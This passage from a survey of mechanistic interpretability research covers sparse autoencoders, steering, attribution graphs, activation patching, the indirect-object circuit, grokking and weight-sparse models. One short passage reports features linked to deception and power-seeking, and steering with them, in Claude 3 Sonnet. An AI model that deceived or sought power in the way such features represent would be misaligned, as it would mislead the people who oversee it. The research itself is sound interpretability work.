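Larger dictionaries add missing features and also split existing ones into more specific features. The dictionary with 512 features has one for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits, and the dictionary with 4,096 has three. One of the three responds more to letters and another more to digits. The third, which at first puzzled the researchers, responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The dictionary with 16,384 features has many more base64 features. In one large dictionary, over a hundred features respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics.

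Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the network has an ideal set of fine-grained features, which a small dictionary summarizes. If so, choosing the wrong dictionary size would do little harm. But the sparsity penalty may also cause some of the splitting. If the network stores "the" and "physics" as separate features, an SAE can lower its penalty by merging them into one feature for "the in physics text". The researchers thought the network does represent some such combinations, since they allow sharper predictions about the next word. They also considered continuous families of features, which a dictionary could divide indefinitely, much as the ten curve detectors divide up all possible orientations.

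The Clarity team claimed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks. Features whose number and boundaries depend on the size of the dictionary may still be useful, but they are harder to call fundamental. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and the Golden Gate Bridge

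In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues tested whether the method worked beyond tiny models by applying it to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic's customers were using at the time. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. They chose the residual stream because it is smaller than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute, and the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract features there.

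On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. "Dead" features, which never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, made up 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the next and 65% of the largest, which left about 12 million working features out of 34 million.

Some features were far more abstract than those in the one-layer model. A single feature could respond to a concept in several languages and in pictures, although the researchers had trained the SAEs only on text. Other features responded to errors in computer code or to discussions of keeping secrets. Anthropic measured the distance between features and found that those for two San Francisco landmarks, Alcatraz Island and Ghirardelli Square, lay near one for another, the Golden Gate Bridge.

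The Golden Gate Bridge feature became the best known. The researchers asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate about 1,000 examples of text that activated it, and all the examples that activated it strongly matched the label. Those that activated it weakly included other bridges and tourist attractions. A reader's critique, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, argues that most of the feature's activations have nothing to do with the bridge, so naming it after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security. Cammarata had run into the same problem with curve detectors.

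The team also steered the model by changing features while it ran. To move feature $i$ from its natural activation $f_i$ to a chosen value $c$, one adds $(c - f_i)\,d_i$ to the residual stream and lets the rest of the model run. When the researchers set the bridge feature to ten times its highest observed activation, the model described itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a steered version, and its post *Golden Gate Claude* describes how the model's replies began to center on the bridge.

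Steering shows that the feature's direction affects the output in a way that fits its label, which examples of text cannot show. But ten times the feature's maximum activation is far outside the model's normal range, so the experiment is weak evidence of what the feature does in ordinary text. Researchers had also already steered models with directions found by other methods.

Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception, power-seeking and bias, and steering with them also changed the model's output. They warned against reading much into this, because a model can represent lying to understand a story without lying itself. They also said their set of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to test whether it captured the model's computations. Google DeepMind later reported disappointing results with SAEs on practical tasks.

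### Transcoders

A list of features is not yet a circuit, which also needs the weights between them. An SAE does not supply these, because its features are typically combinations of a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. The effect of one feature on another through an MLP layer then depends on everything else that is active. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoid this by replacing the layer altogether. An SAE copies a layer's activations, while a transcoder takes the layer's input $x$ and imitates its output:

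$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training again combines the error with an L1 penalty on the feature activations $z$.

Suppose feature $i$ in an early layer writes the direction $d_i$ into the residual stream, and feature $j$ in a later layer detects the direction $e_j$. The direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ is

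$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j).$$

The product $d_i \cdot e_j$ is the same for every input, like the weight between two neurons in InceptionV1, and only the activation $z_i$ changes. If the weight is 0.6 and the activation is 5, the contribution is 3. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as good as SAEs for sparsity, accuracy and ease of interpretation.

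### How Anthropic builds an attribution graph

In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers based on this idea. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests it on an 18-layer model. The method uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If several layers in a row strengthen the same feature, the cross-layer transcoder can represent this as one feature instead of several near-identical ones.

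Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder produces what the paper calls a replacement model. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on only about half of a varied set of prompts. The researchers therefore build a more exact version for each prompt they study. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP output and the transcoder's imitation, and add the differences back as error terms. This version gives the same output as the original model, but only on that prompt (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026).

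They also fix the attention patterns and the scaling factors of layer normalization at the values recorded on the prompt. With these fixed, each feature's total before its threshold is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the contribution from a source $s$ to a target $t$ as

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

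the activation of the source times the weight between them, which here includes any route through the fixed attention heads. If one feature contributes 3, another contributes 1 and an error term contributes −0.5, the target's total is 3.5.

The attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions, with the input tokens at one end and the possible next tokens at the other. It can contain thousands of features, so a program removes those with little influence on the output. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

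### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. In one example, the model correctly completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have stored this answer as a single association, or it might work out the state first.

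In the graph, a group of features for Dallas excites a group for Texas. Features for the words "capital" and "state" excite another group that makes the model name a capital city. The Texas group and the name-a-capital group both raise the logit of "Austin" directly, and they also excite features that specifically promote that word. The Dallas features connect directly to those "Austin" features too, so the graph shows both a route through Texas and a shortcut that skips it.

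Lindsey and colleagues treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the name-a-capital features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the name-a-capital features and left the Texas features mostly unchanged. In both cases the "Austin" features weakened, as the graph predicts.

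In the most convincing test, the team replaced the Texas features, the middle step, with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but the model answered "Sacramento". The same method worked with features for Georgia, British Columbia, China and the Byzantine Empire, although some had to be applied more strongly than others. Replacing the Texas features should not have produced the correct capital of another place if they had only accompanied the answer without helping to cause it.

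More surprisingly, the same method showed that when Claude writes the second line of a couplet, features for possible rhyming words are active before the line begins. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the two papers, the model chooses the last word and then writes a line that leads to it. Changing the rhyme features changed both the last word and the words leading up to it.

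These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then a graph captures only part of the mechanism. They also judged for themselves what counted as insight. According to Anthropic's summary, a person needs a few hours to understand the graph of a prompt with only tens of words.

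### What the graphs leave out

The error terms make a graph's arithmetic exact, but nobody knows what they represent. If much of the influence on an answer flows through them, the graph leaves an important part of the computation unexplained. The labeled path may still be real, as the Dallas experiments suggest, but the graph doesn't show the others.

Another limitation of attribution graphs is that they hold attention patterns fixed. They can show that information moved from an earlier position to the current one, but not why a head attended there. An induction head searches for an earlier token to copy entirely through its attention pattern, so the graphs omit the central step of the kind of mechanism that Anthropic had understood best in small models.

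An attribution graph also covers a single prompt, whereas the Clarity team's curve circuit applied to every image. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that they studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference weights, which they consider a central obstacle to describing circuits that hold for all inputs. These are nonzero weights between unrelated features, and they arise because features in superposition have overlapping directions. Anyone who reads the weights alone will find many such meaningless connections. On a single prompt, almost all features are inactive, and a weight from an inactive feature contributes nothing.

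Even a transcoder with no error could give a wrong explanation, because different procedures can produce the same result. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same ordered list. An explanation is mechanistically faithful if it describes the procedure the network actually uses.

Olah's toy network computes the absolute value of each number in a list separately, and one particular list appears repeatedly in the training data. The transcoder learns a feature that recognizes this list as a whole, although no part of the network does. The L1 penalty favors this false explanation. If the repeated list is (1, 1, 1), a faithful transcoder needs three features with activation 1 each, for a penalty of $3\lambda$. A single feature that writes all three outputs at once gives the same result with an activation of $\sqrt{3}$,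 for a penalty of about $1.73\lambda$.

Cross-layer transcoders have a related weakness, which is that they can represent a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this on a toy network that performs logical operations in a known sequence. A feature in an early layer can write directly to the output of a later layer, so the transcoder can skip the intermediate result.

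In the Dallas graph, this error could have created or exaggerated the shortcut from Dallas to "Austin". It is less likely to explain the route through Texas, because the known bias removes intermediate steps and the replacement experiments changed the original model's answer. But those experiments tested a step that the graph had already shown. When a transcoder merges a step into a shortcut, the step is missing from the graph, so researchers can't find it there to replace it.

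## How other groups took up circuits research, 2021–2025

Anthropic tested its attribution graphs by changing features and observing the effect on the model. By then, this kind of experiment was the main source of evidence for researchers elsewhere. Like the Clarity team, they wanted to find the small part of a network that produces a behavior. But weights are hard to interpret in a language model, so most of these researchers changed activations instead.

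### Activation patching

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe activation patching as overwriting some of a model's activations with ones saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with two prompts. The source prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and the target prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The researcher runs both prompts and saves the activations, then runs the target prompt again, replacing the activation at one layer and token position with the one from the source run. If the output shifts toward "Paris", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two cases. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the information is.

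Researchers usually measure a patch's effect by the difference between two logits. Suppose the logit for "Paris" is 4 higher than the logit for "Rome" in the source run and 4 lower in the target run. If a patch changes the difference from −4 to 2, it has covered 6 of the 8 units between the two runs, or 75%.

A large weight between two components shows that one could affect the other, but on a given input the first may be inactive, or a third component may cancel its effect. Patching is a stricter test than reading weights because it measures the effect on that input. It shows where a piece of information matters, but not how the network computes it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that patching could lead to different interpretations depending on the measure used and how the input was altered. It recommends replacing a word with a similar one,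 since some other alterations seem to push the model outside its normal behavior.

### Indirect objects in GPT-2 small

The best-known study of this kind is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), from Redwood Research. It examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences with two names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small is the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. On 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, it gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

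One can solve the task by finding the names, dropping the one that appears twice, and giving the other. The researchers found 26 attention heads that together do roughly this.

The researchers worked backward from the output. For each head, they ran the model on an ordinary sentence but substituted the output the head gives when three unrelated names replace the original ones. A normal patch would also affect every later head that uses this output, so they made the substitution only along the direct routes from the head to a chosen target and let the rest of the model run as usual. They called this path patching. With the logits as the target, three heads near the end of the model had a large positive effect. These "name movers" attend to "Mary" and copy it. The researchers next targeted the name movers' queries and continued back through the model in the same way, sorting the heads into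 seven groups.

| Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | The word after the first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal a repeated name |
| Induction | The second "John" | Attend to the word after the first "John" and give the same signal |
| S-inhibition | The final "to" | Pick up the signal and turn the name movers away from "John" |
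| Name mover | The final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | The final "to" | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | The final "to" | Take over if the name movers are missing |

The signal mostly contains the position of the first "John", not the name itself. When the team altered the position information coming from the duplicate-token and induction heads, the logit difference dropped by at least 88% of the amount it dropped when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but not its position caused less than 8% of that drop. The induction heads here therefore mark a place in the sentence instead of predicting the next token, as Anthropic had described. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads do this.

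They acknowledged that their circuits are coarser than Olah's, because the parts are whole attention heads instead of features. For lack of time, they also skipped the analysis of weights that Anthropic had done for induction heads. But they tested their explanation more systematically than the Clarity team had. To run the circuit on its own, they replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar but removes the information about which name is repeated. If $F$ is the average logit difference, $M$ the model and $C$ the circuit, the first test is whether

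$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's performance. A smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads came even closer, with a gap of 0.1. Good performance is therefore not enough to show that an explanation is complete. If a model contains two copies of a circuit and either is sufficient, someone who found only one would still get a perfect score.

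The second test, completeness, deals with this problem by removing the same set of heads $K$ from both the circuit and the model and comparing what remains:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|.$$

This gap should be small for every choice of $K$. It was small when the researchers removed random heads or a whole group, but when they searched for the worst case, they found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Earlier, when the team removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference had fallen by only 5%, because backup heads began to copy "Mary" instead. In the third test, which looks for unnecessary parts, removing any head in the circuit changed the result by at least 1% of the original difference.

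The circuit detects repeated names, so the team also predicted that repeating the indirect object would cause errors. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part about the gift, the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" in 23% of cases, compared with 0.7% normally. Adding another "John" instead lowered the figure to 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

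The study explains most of what the attention heads do on one family of sentences. It leaves out the MLP layers, although the model could not do the task when the team removed every one after the first. Researchers still use the task as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* used it in 2026, partly because the paper's findings could be compared with the known circuit.

### Causal scrubbing

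Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, also from 2022, proposed a general way to test such explanations. It treats an explanation as a claim about which activations one can swap without changing the model's behavior.

Suppose a network checks whether the parentheses in a text are balanced, and someone claims that one head's output depends only on whether the text has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. If the claim is right, the network should give the same answer when the head's output on a text with equal numbers is replaced with its output on any other such text. Activations that are irrelevant according to the explanation can be replaced with those from any text. The method makes all these replacements together and measures how much of the behavior remains. If much of it is lost, the explanation is missing something. Redwood applied the method to a parentheses checker and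 to induction in a small language model.

Causal scrubbing is stricter than patching one head because it tests what an explanation rules out as well as the parts it names. It also replaces activations with ones from real inputs, whereas an average may be a value the head never produces. But a vague explanation can pass easily, so a pass is more informative when the explanation is specific. For example, if someone claims only that every activation depends on the whole input, there is nothing to exchange and the behavior does not change.

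From 2020 onward, a group at Stanford developed a similar idea, causal abstraction, in which researchers propose a simple causal model of a task and test whether parts of the network play the roles of its variables. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, an early version helped explain how transformers handle negation when judging whether one sentence follows from another. Geiger (2025), who led much of this work, has since used causal abstraction as a common framework for describing patching, causal scrubbing and circuit analysis.

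### How a small network learned modular addition

Neel Nanda, by then an independent researcher, chose a task simple enough that he could reverse engineer the whole network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, where the sum starts again from 0 after 112. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible questions. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen questions rose to nearly 100%. Other researchers had already named this delayed improvement grokking, but nobody knew what changed inside the network.

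The network learned to add by rotating around a circle, as on a clock. To add 5 hours to 9 o'clock, one can turn the 9 into an angle of 270 degrees and the 5 into 150 degrees. The total is 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network represents each number $a$ by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go around the circle. Its attention and MLP layers then use the rules for adding angles:

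$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

For each possible answer $c$, the final matrices calculate

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc),$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct sum.

With $k = 1$, an answer that is wrong by one still scores 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer's 1. The network therefore combines five frequencies, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 in total and an answer that is wrong by one scores about −2.

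The researchers found these five frequencies in the embedding, the neurons and the output. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency. Removing everything except the five frequencies from the logits cut the loss by 70%, so the removed parts had only been adding noise. Removing the ten directions that carry the five frequencies out of the MLP layer raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from random guessing. This account is much more complete than the account of indirect objects, where tests on some sets of heads exposed large gaps.

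Once the team knew the algorithm, they could track its development during training. Their measures included the loss with only the five frequencies left in the logits and the loss on the training questions with those frequencies removed. For roughly the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized the training questions. From then until about pass 9,400, it built up the circular algorithm, but accuracy on unseen questions barely changed because the memorized answers still interfered. Weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training, favored the algorithm because it needed smaller weights than memorization did. Accuracy on unseen questions improved suddenly only when the network discarded the memorized answers.

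Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would occur, and their two measures apply only to this task. The analysis also took a great deal of manual effort, even though the network had only one layer. Still, the work is one of the strongest answers to Olah's challenge to understand one network completely.

Later studies used modular addition to test universality, the Clarity team's third claim. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis to other mathematical groups, such as the ways of reordering a set of objects. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that other researchers found that changing the training settings could make a network learn a different mechanism for the same task. The claim ran into difficulty even in a case where researchers could compare whole algorithms.

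### Google DeepMind, Goodfire and the universities

Nanda later joined Google DeepMind, which was also home to work on making patching cheaper. Patching one component at a time needs a separate run for each, which becomes expensive in a large model. Attribution patching estimates the effect from a gradient instead,

$$\Delta \approx (a_{\text{source}} - a_{\text{target}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a},$$

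where $L$ is the chosen measure of the output and $a$ the activation. One backward pass gives an estimate for every component, but the estimate can be poor when the effect is far from linear. DeepMind reduced its emphasis on full reverse engineering in 2025.

Goodfire, which Tom McGrath joined, repeated Anthropic's circuit tracing on a simple mechanism. University groups mostly contributed methods and tests, such as Stanford's causal abstraction, and held regular meetings in New England on mechanistic interpretability.

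### OpenAI after the Clarity team

Nick Cammarata had sorted more than 800 image patches by hand to describe one curve detector. He then proposed at OpenAI that GPT-4 do this kind of work, according to the contribution notes in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 reads passages of text with a neuron's activation at each token and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). It then uses only the explanation to predict the neuron's activations, and a score measures how well the predictions match the actual activations. OpenAI published explanations and scores for every neuron in GPT-2.

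The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, according to an announcement by Leike, Wu and colleagues that AI Singapore (2024) reposted. They added that even a high-scoring explanation may fail on unusual text, because the score describes only a correlation. The score also gave explanations too much credit for covering every case where a neuron fires, and penalized them too little for wrongly predicting that it will. For example, one neuron fired at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but the explanation that it responds to "stop" in general still scored well. The method was also expensive. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, later estimated that explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with its own method and an open model, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

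OpenAI next turned to sparse autoencoders, as Anthropic had. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, including former Clarity team member Gabriel Goh, replaced the sparsity penalty with a rule that keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 2$, activations of (5, 3, 0.4, 0.1) become (5, 3, 0, 0). This avoids the penalty's tendency to understate how strong a feature is, and lets researchers choose directly how many features are active.

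"Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders" (OpenAI, 2024) describes a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features trained on GPT-4's residual stream. Only 7% of the features were dead, compared with 65% in Anthropic's largest dictionary. Initializing the encoder vectors as copies of the feature directions helped, as did an extra loss term that trained dead features to reconstruct some of the remaining error.

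The team also proposed a more demanding test of how much an SAE captures. By the measure Anthropic had used for its one-layer model, the large SAE recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. But that measure compares the SAE's reconstruction with deleting the residual stream, which damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues therefore estimated how much computation it would take to train a model that matched GPT-4's performance when the SAE's reconstruction was inserted, and found that it was 10% of what GPT-4 had required. The SAE thus lost a great deal, and high percentages reported for other SAEs may also overstate how much they capture.

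In November 2025, OpenAI took a different approach and trained models whose weights are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was not zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread a concept over many neurons.

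The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. Among models with the same overall performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. Removing only the circuit's parts severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

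One task was to close a Python string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In the first layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the answer. The circuit has nine connections. Its main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, so Gao and colleagues hoped that researchers could understand such a circuit without first choosing a task.

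Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a nested list with two open brackets gives 0.2 and a simple list with one gives 0.1, so the circuit distinguishes them. But if the nested list has 40 tokens, the average is 0.05, and the circuit closes only one bracket. The researchers predicted that the model would make this mistake on long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which is strong evidence for the explanation because the team had not chosen those models for their circuits.

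The team explained three circuits in detail, each of which took about a day of a researcher's time. It had picked the tasks for their apparent simplicity. The bracket circuit's main channels had 283 connections to the rest of the model, and parts that the team left out of its account had another 1,217. Some neurons still had several meanings.

The main drawback of sparse models is the computation they need, which Gao and colleagues estimate at 100 to 1,000 times that of ordinary models of the same ability. They write that sparse models "are unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities", and hope instead to build interpretable models up to about the level of GPT-3 and look for patterns that also occur in larger systems. They also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with small networks to translate between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse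 model and translated the change to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second test, on colons and line breaks, had a weaker effect. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that the approach is not guaranteed to work on more capable systems.

Work on weight-sparse models returns to the Clarity team's original method, because the connections in these models mean the same thing on every input, unlike those in an attribution graph. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found explanations for a substantial fraction of individual nonzero weights in such models, far more than in ordinary ones. Unlike InceptionV1, however, these models were trained to be easy to understand.

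### Did Olah's group found the field?

Saphra and Wiegreffe challenge the idea that mechanistic interpretability began with Olah, an impression that the shared name and the Clarity team's reputation can give. By 2016, language researchers were studying how neural networks represent grammar, and in 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop on the subject. One common method was probing, which trains a small classifier to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information, though the network may not use it. Researchers soon found that some probes did better on random representations than on trained ones, and they developed stricter controls. They also linked single neurons to sentiment and syntax, and in many cases checked the results by intervening on the neurons.

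Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the first use of activation patching on neural networks to two groups in 2020, led by Jesse Vig and Atticus Geiger. A popular 2022 guide by Nanda instead credited a later paper on editing facts in language models. Wang and colleagues, however, credited Vig's group for the work on which they based path patching.

Such oversights happened partly because the communities barely met. Until mid-2023, people who called their work mechanistic mostly published on forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops, and some opposed wider publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI development. Many had come from outside language research, drawn by concern about AI risk. Academic researchers often did not know these forums existed, and later complained that the newcomers were reinventing their methods. But the newcomers had money and enthusiasm, and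 many academics also began to call their work mechanistic.

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish several meanings of "mechanistic". In the narrow technical sense, it means finding the causal steps inside a network, which some academics were already doing. In a cultural sense, it refers to a particular community whose core Olah's group created, so the same experiment could count as mechanistic or not depending on who published it.

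Olah's group deserves credit for naming the field and for explaining neurons through the weights between them, an approach Saphra and Wiegreffe call crucial and novel in computer vision. Its members also went beyond earlier studies of individual attention heads by showing how pairs of heads form induction heads. Probing, patching and much of the work on single neurons came from others, and language researchers had been using sparse representations since at least 2018. Barez and colleagues reasonably describe the field's name as a term under which scattered communities came together. Olah's group founded one of those communities, but others had already begun studying what happens inside neural networks.

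The best-known group can also get credit for other groups' work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit in detail and attributes it to Anthropic.

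## How the methods and the writing style were taught to newcomers, 2021–2026

When Distill's editors paused the journal, they advised authors to publish on their own websites. Olah's group at Anthropic had its first transformer paper ready in December 2021, and would once have submitted it to Distill. Instead, Anthropic followed David Ha's example and built its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread.

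In the same week as the paper, the group posted exercises, several videos and notes on two pieces of software. Outsiders could download PySvelte, which connects Python programs to interactive web diagrams. The other note only described Garcon, the tool the team used to examine large models.

Olah and his colleagues had recorded the videos for researchers at other institutions. In the Transformer Circuits Thread's *Transformer Circuit Videos*, they compare the recordings to talks about early results at a research group meeting and warn that the videos may well contain errors. A reader who watched the whole series called the format "interestingly novel" in the forum discussion *Transformer Circuits*. One of the researchers replied that the paper covered about the first half of the videos and that a second paper, on the bump that induction heads cause in the loss curve, would cover much of the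 rest. The second paper came out in March 2022, so for almost three months outsiders had to learn about that work mainly from the rough recordings.

### Writing attention weights by hand

Each exercise on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes a task for one or two attention heads, and the reader writes down the weights that perform it. The team had done the same to make sure it understood a mechanism down to the individual weights.

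In one exercise, two heads in successive layers both attend to the previous token, and each can copy four numbers. The first head copies four numbers from the previous token into an unused part of the residual stream. The second copies three more from the previous token, plus one that the first head had already moved there from the token before it. Together they give the current token seven numbers about the previous token and one about the token two places back, although neither head attends that far. Working this out makes a reader less likely to assume that every head has a single job.

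A harder exercise builds the kind of induction head that researchers suspected in GPT-2, which works with positions. Suppose the model marks position $n$ by a point on a circle, $(\cos \alpha n, \sin \alpha n)$, so that each token turns the point by an angle $\alpha$. To attend to the previous token, a head turns its own point back by one step to form the query and leaves the keys as they are. Its score for position $j$ is then

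$$q_n \cdot k_j = \cos(\alpha(n-1))\cos(\alpha j) + \sin(\alpha(n-1))\sin(\alpha j) = \cos(\alpha(n-1-j)),$$

which is largest when $j = n-1$. One circle gives a blurred answer, so the head adds up several. With made-up circles that turn 30 and 90 degrees per token, a head at position 5 gives position 4 a score of 2. It gives positions 3 and 5 about 0.87 each, and position 0 gets 0.5 because the faster circle has come all the way around. This is the trigonometry Nanda later found in the network that adds modulo 113.

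The reader completes the induction head by applying the same rotation, in the opposite direction, to the position that an earlier head has copied. In models with rotary attention, the numbers a head copies don't include position, so the last exercise builds the other mechanism, which uses a previous-token head. The exercises require neither a computer nor access to a model. They prove only that a set of weights could do the job, so a researcher still has to check whether a trained network does it that way.

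### Notes from a lab meeting

From May 2023 the group also published its *Circuits Updates*. By early July 2026, 19 of the 55 items Anthropic had listed on the site were *Circuits Updates*. Some of the notes describe work that the team expects to publish properly later, and others make points too small for a paper. The team asks readers to treat the notes like a colleague's few minutes at a lab meeting, and the wording of this request is the same in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) and in October 2026.

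In its July 2023 notes, the team reconsidered two earlier results. It had trained a toy network on datasets of various sizes and could not explain what the network did with the medium-sized ones. The team had worried that this case might be a counterexample to the idea that networks store features in superposition, but the cause was that training had failed to find the best solution. The team had also described a small model in which several heads shared a task, and had called this attention head superposition. When it worked out the algorithm in a simpler version, it found that one head always predicted a continuation and the other canceled the prediction whenever an earlier token was missing. The team was no longer sure the name was right.

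The team also used the notes to report failures. In January 2024 Anthropic described an unsuccessful attempt to understand tiny networks that recognize handwritten digits, some with only 16 neurons in the layer under study, and added that the field had had little success with the MLP layers of small networks trained on real data. A beginner might well choose such a network because it looks easy, and few journals would publish a paper warning against it.

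Other notes contain practical knowledge that people normally pick up from colleagues. In April 2024 Anthropic published its full recipe for training sparse autoencoders, including the learning rate, the batch size and the schedule for raising the sparsity penalty, but said it had not tested every choice separately. In the same update, the team described an unfinished idea for training the autoencoder so that its features also had few effects on the model's output. The team did not expect to return to this for several months and suggested that someone else might investigate it.

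Reading the notes is only partly like attending a lab meeting. People at a meeting know the speaker, can interrupt with questions, and usually hear a week later whether the result held up. A newcomer reading a web page has none of this and can't easily tell which remarks the team would still defend. The notes probably help experienced researchers on balance, since the alternative is often no publication at all. They are riskier for beginners, who may mistake a rough note from a famous group for a finding.

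### Two essays about taste

Olah also wrote about how to choose problems. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) explains what he hoped researchers could do once they had dealt with superposition. He said nearly all of its ideas were already in his group's papers, but buried there. He hoped features would turn out to form organized families, as curve detectors do, so that a person could understand millions of them without studying each one. He also hoped to find larger structures, comparable to the organs of a body.

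In the essay, Olah defends starting with the smallest parts. His example is a layer of an image classifier that detects snouts, fur and eyes but does not yet combine them into a dog's head. A researcher looking for a dog-head detector can train a probe on that layer, and the probe will succeed because the parts together predict a head very well. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the layer has a dog-head detector. Someone who works upward from the weights avoids this particular mistake.

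Olah encouraged researchers to follow their own tastes, including their sense of beauty, and expected this to produce more insight than working backward from safety goals. He admitted an aesthetic dislike of letting AI systems do the interpreting, and compared it to how many mathematicians feel about the computer proof of the four color theorem, which no person can follow. His more practical objection was that people would have to trust one AI system to check another. He accepted that human analysis might not be enough.

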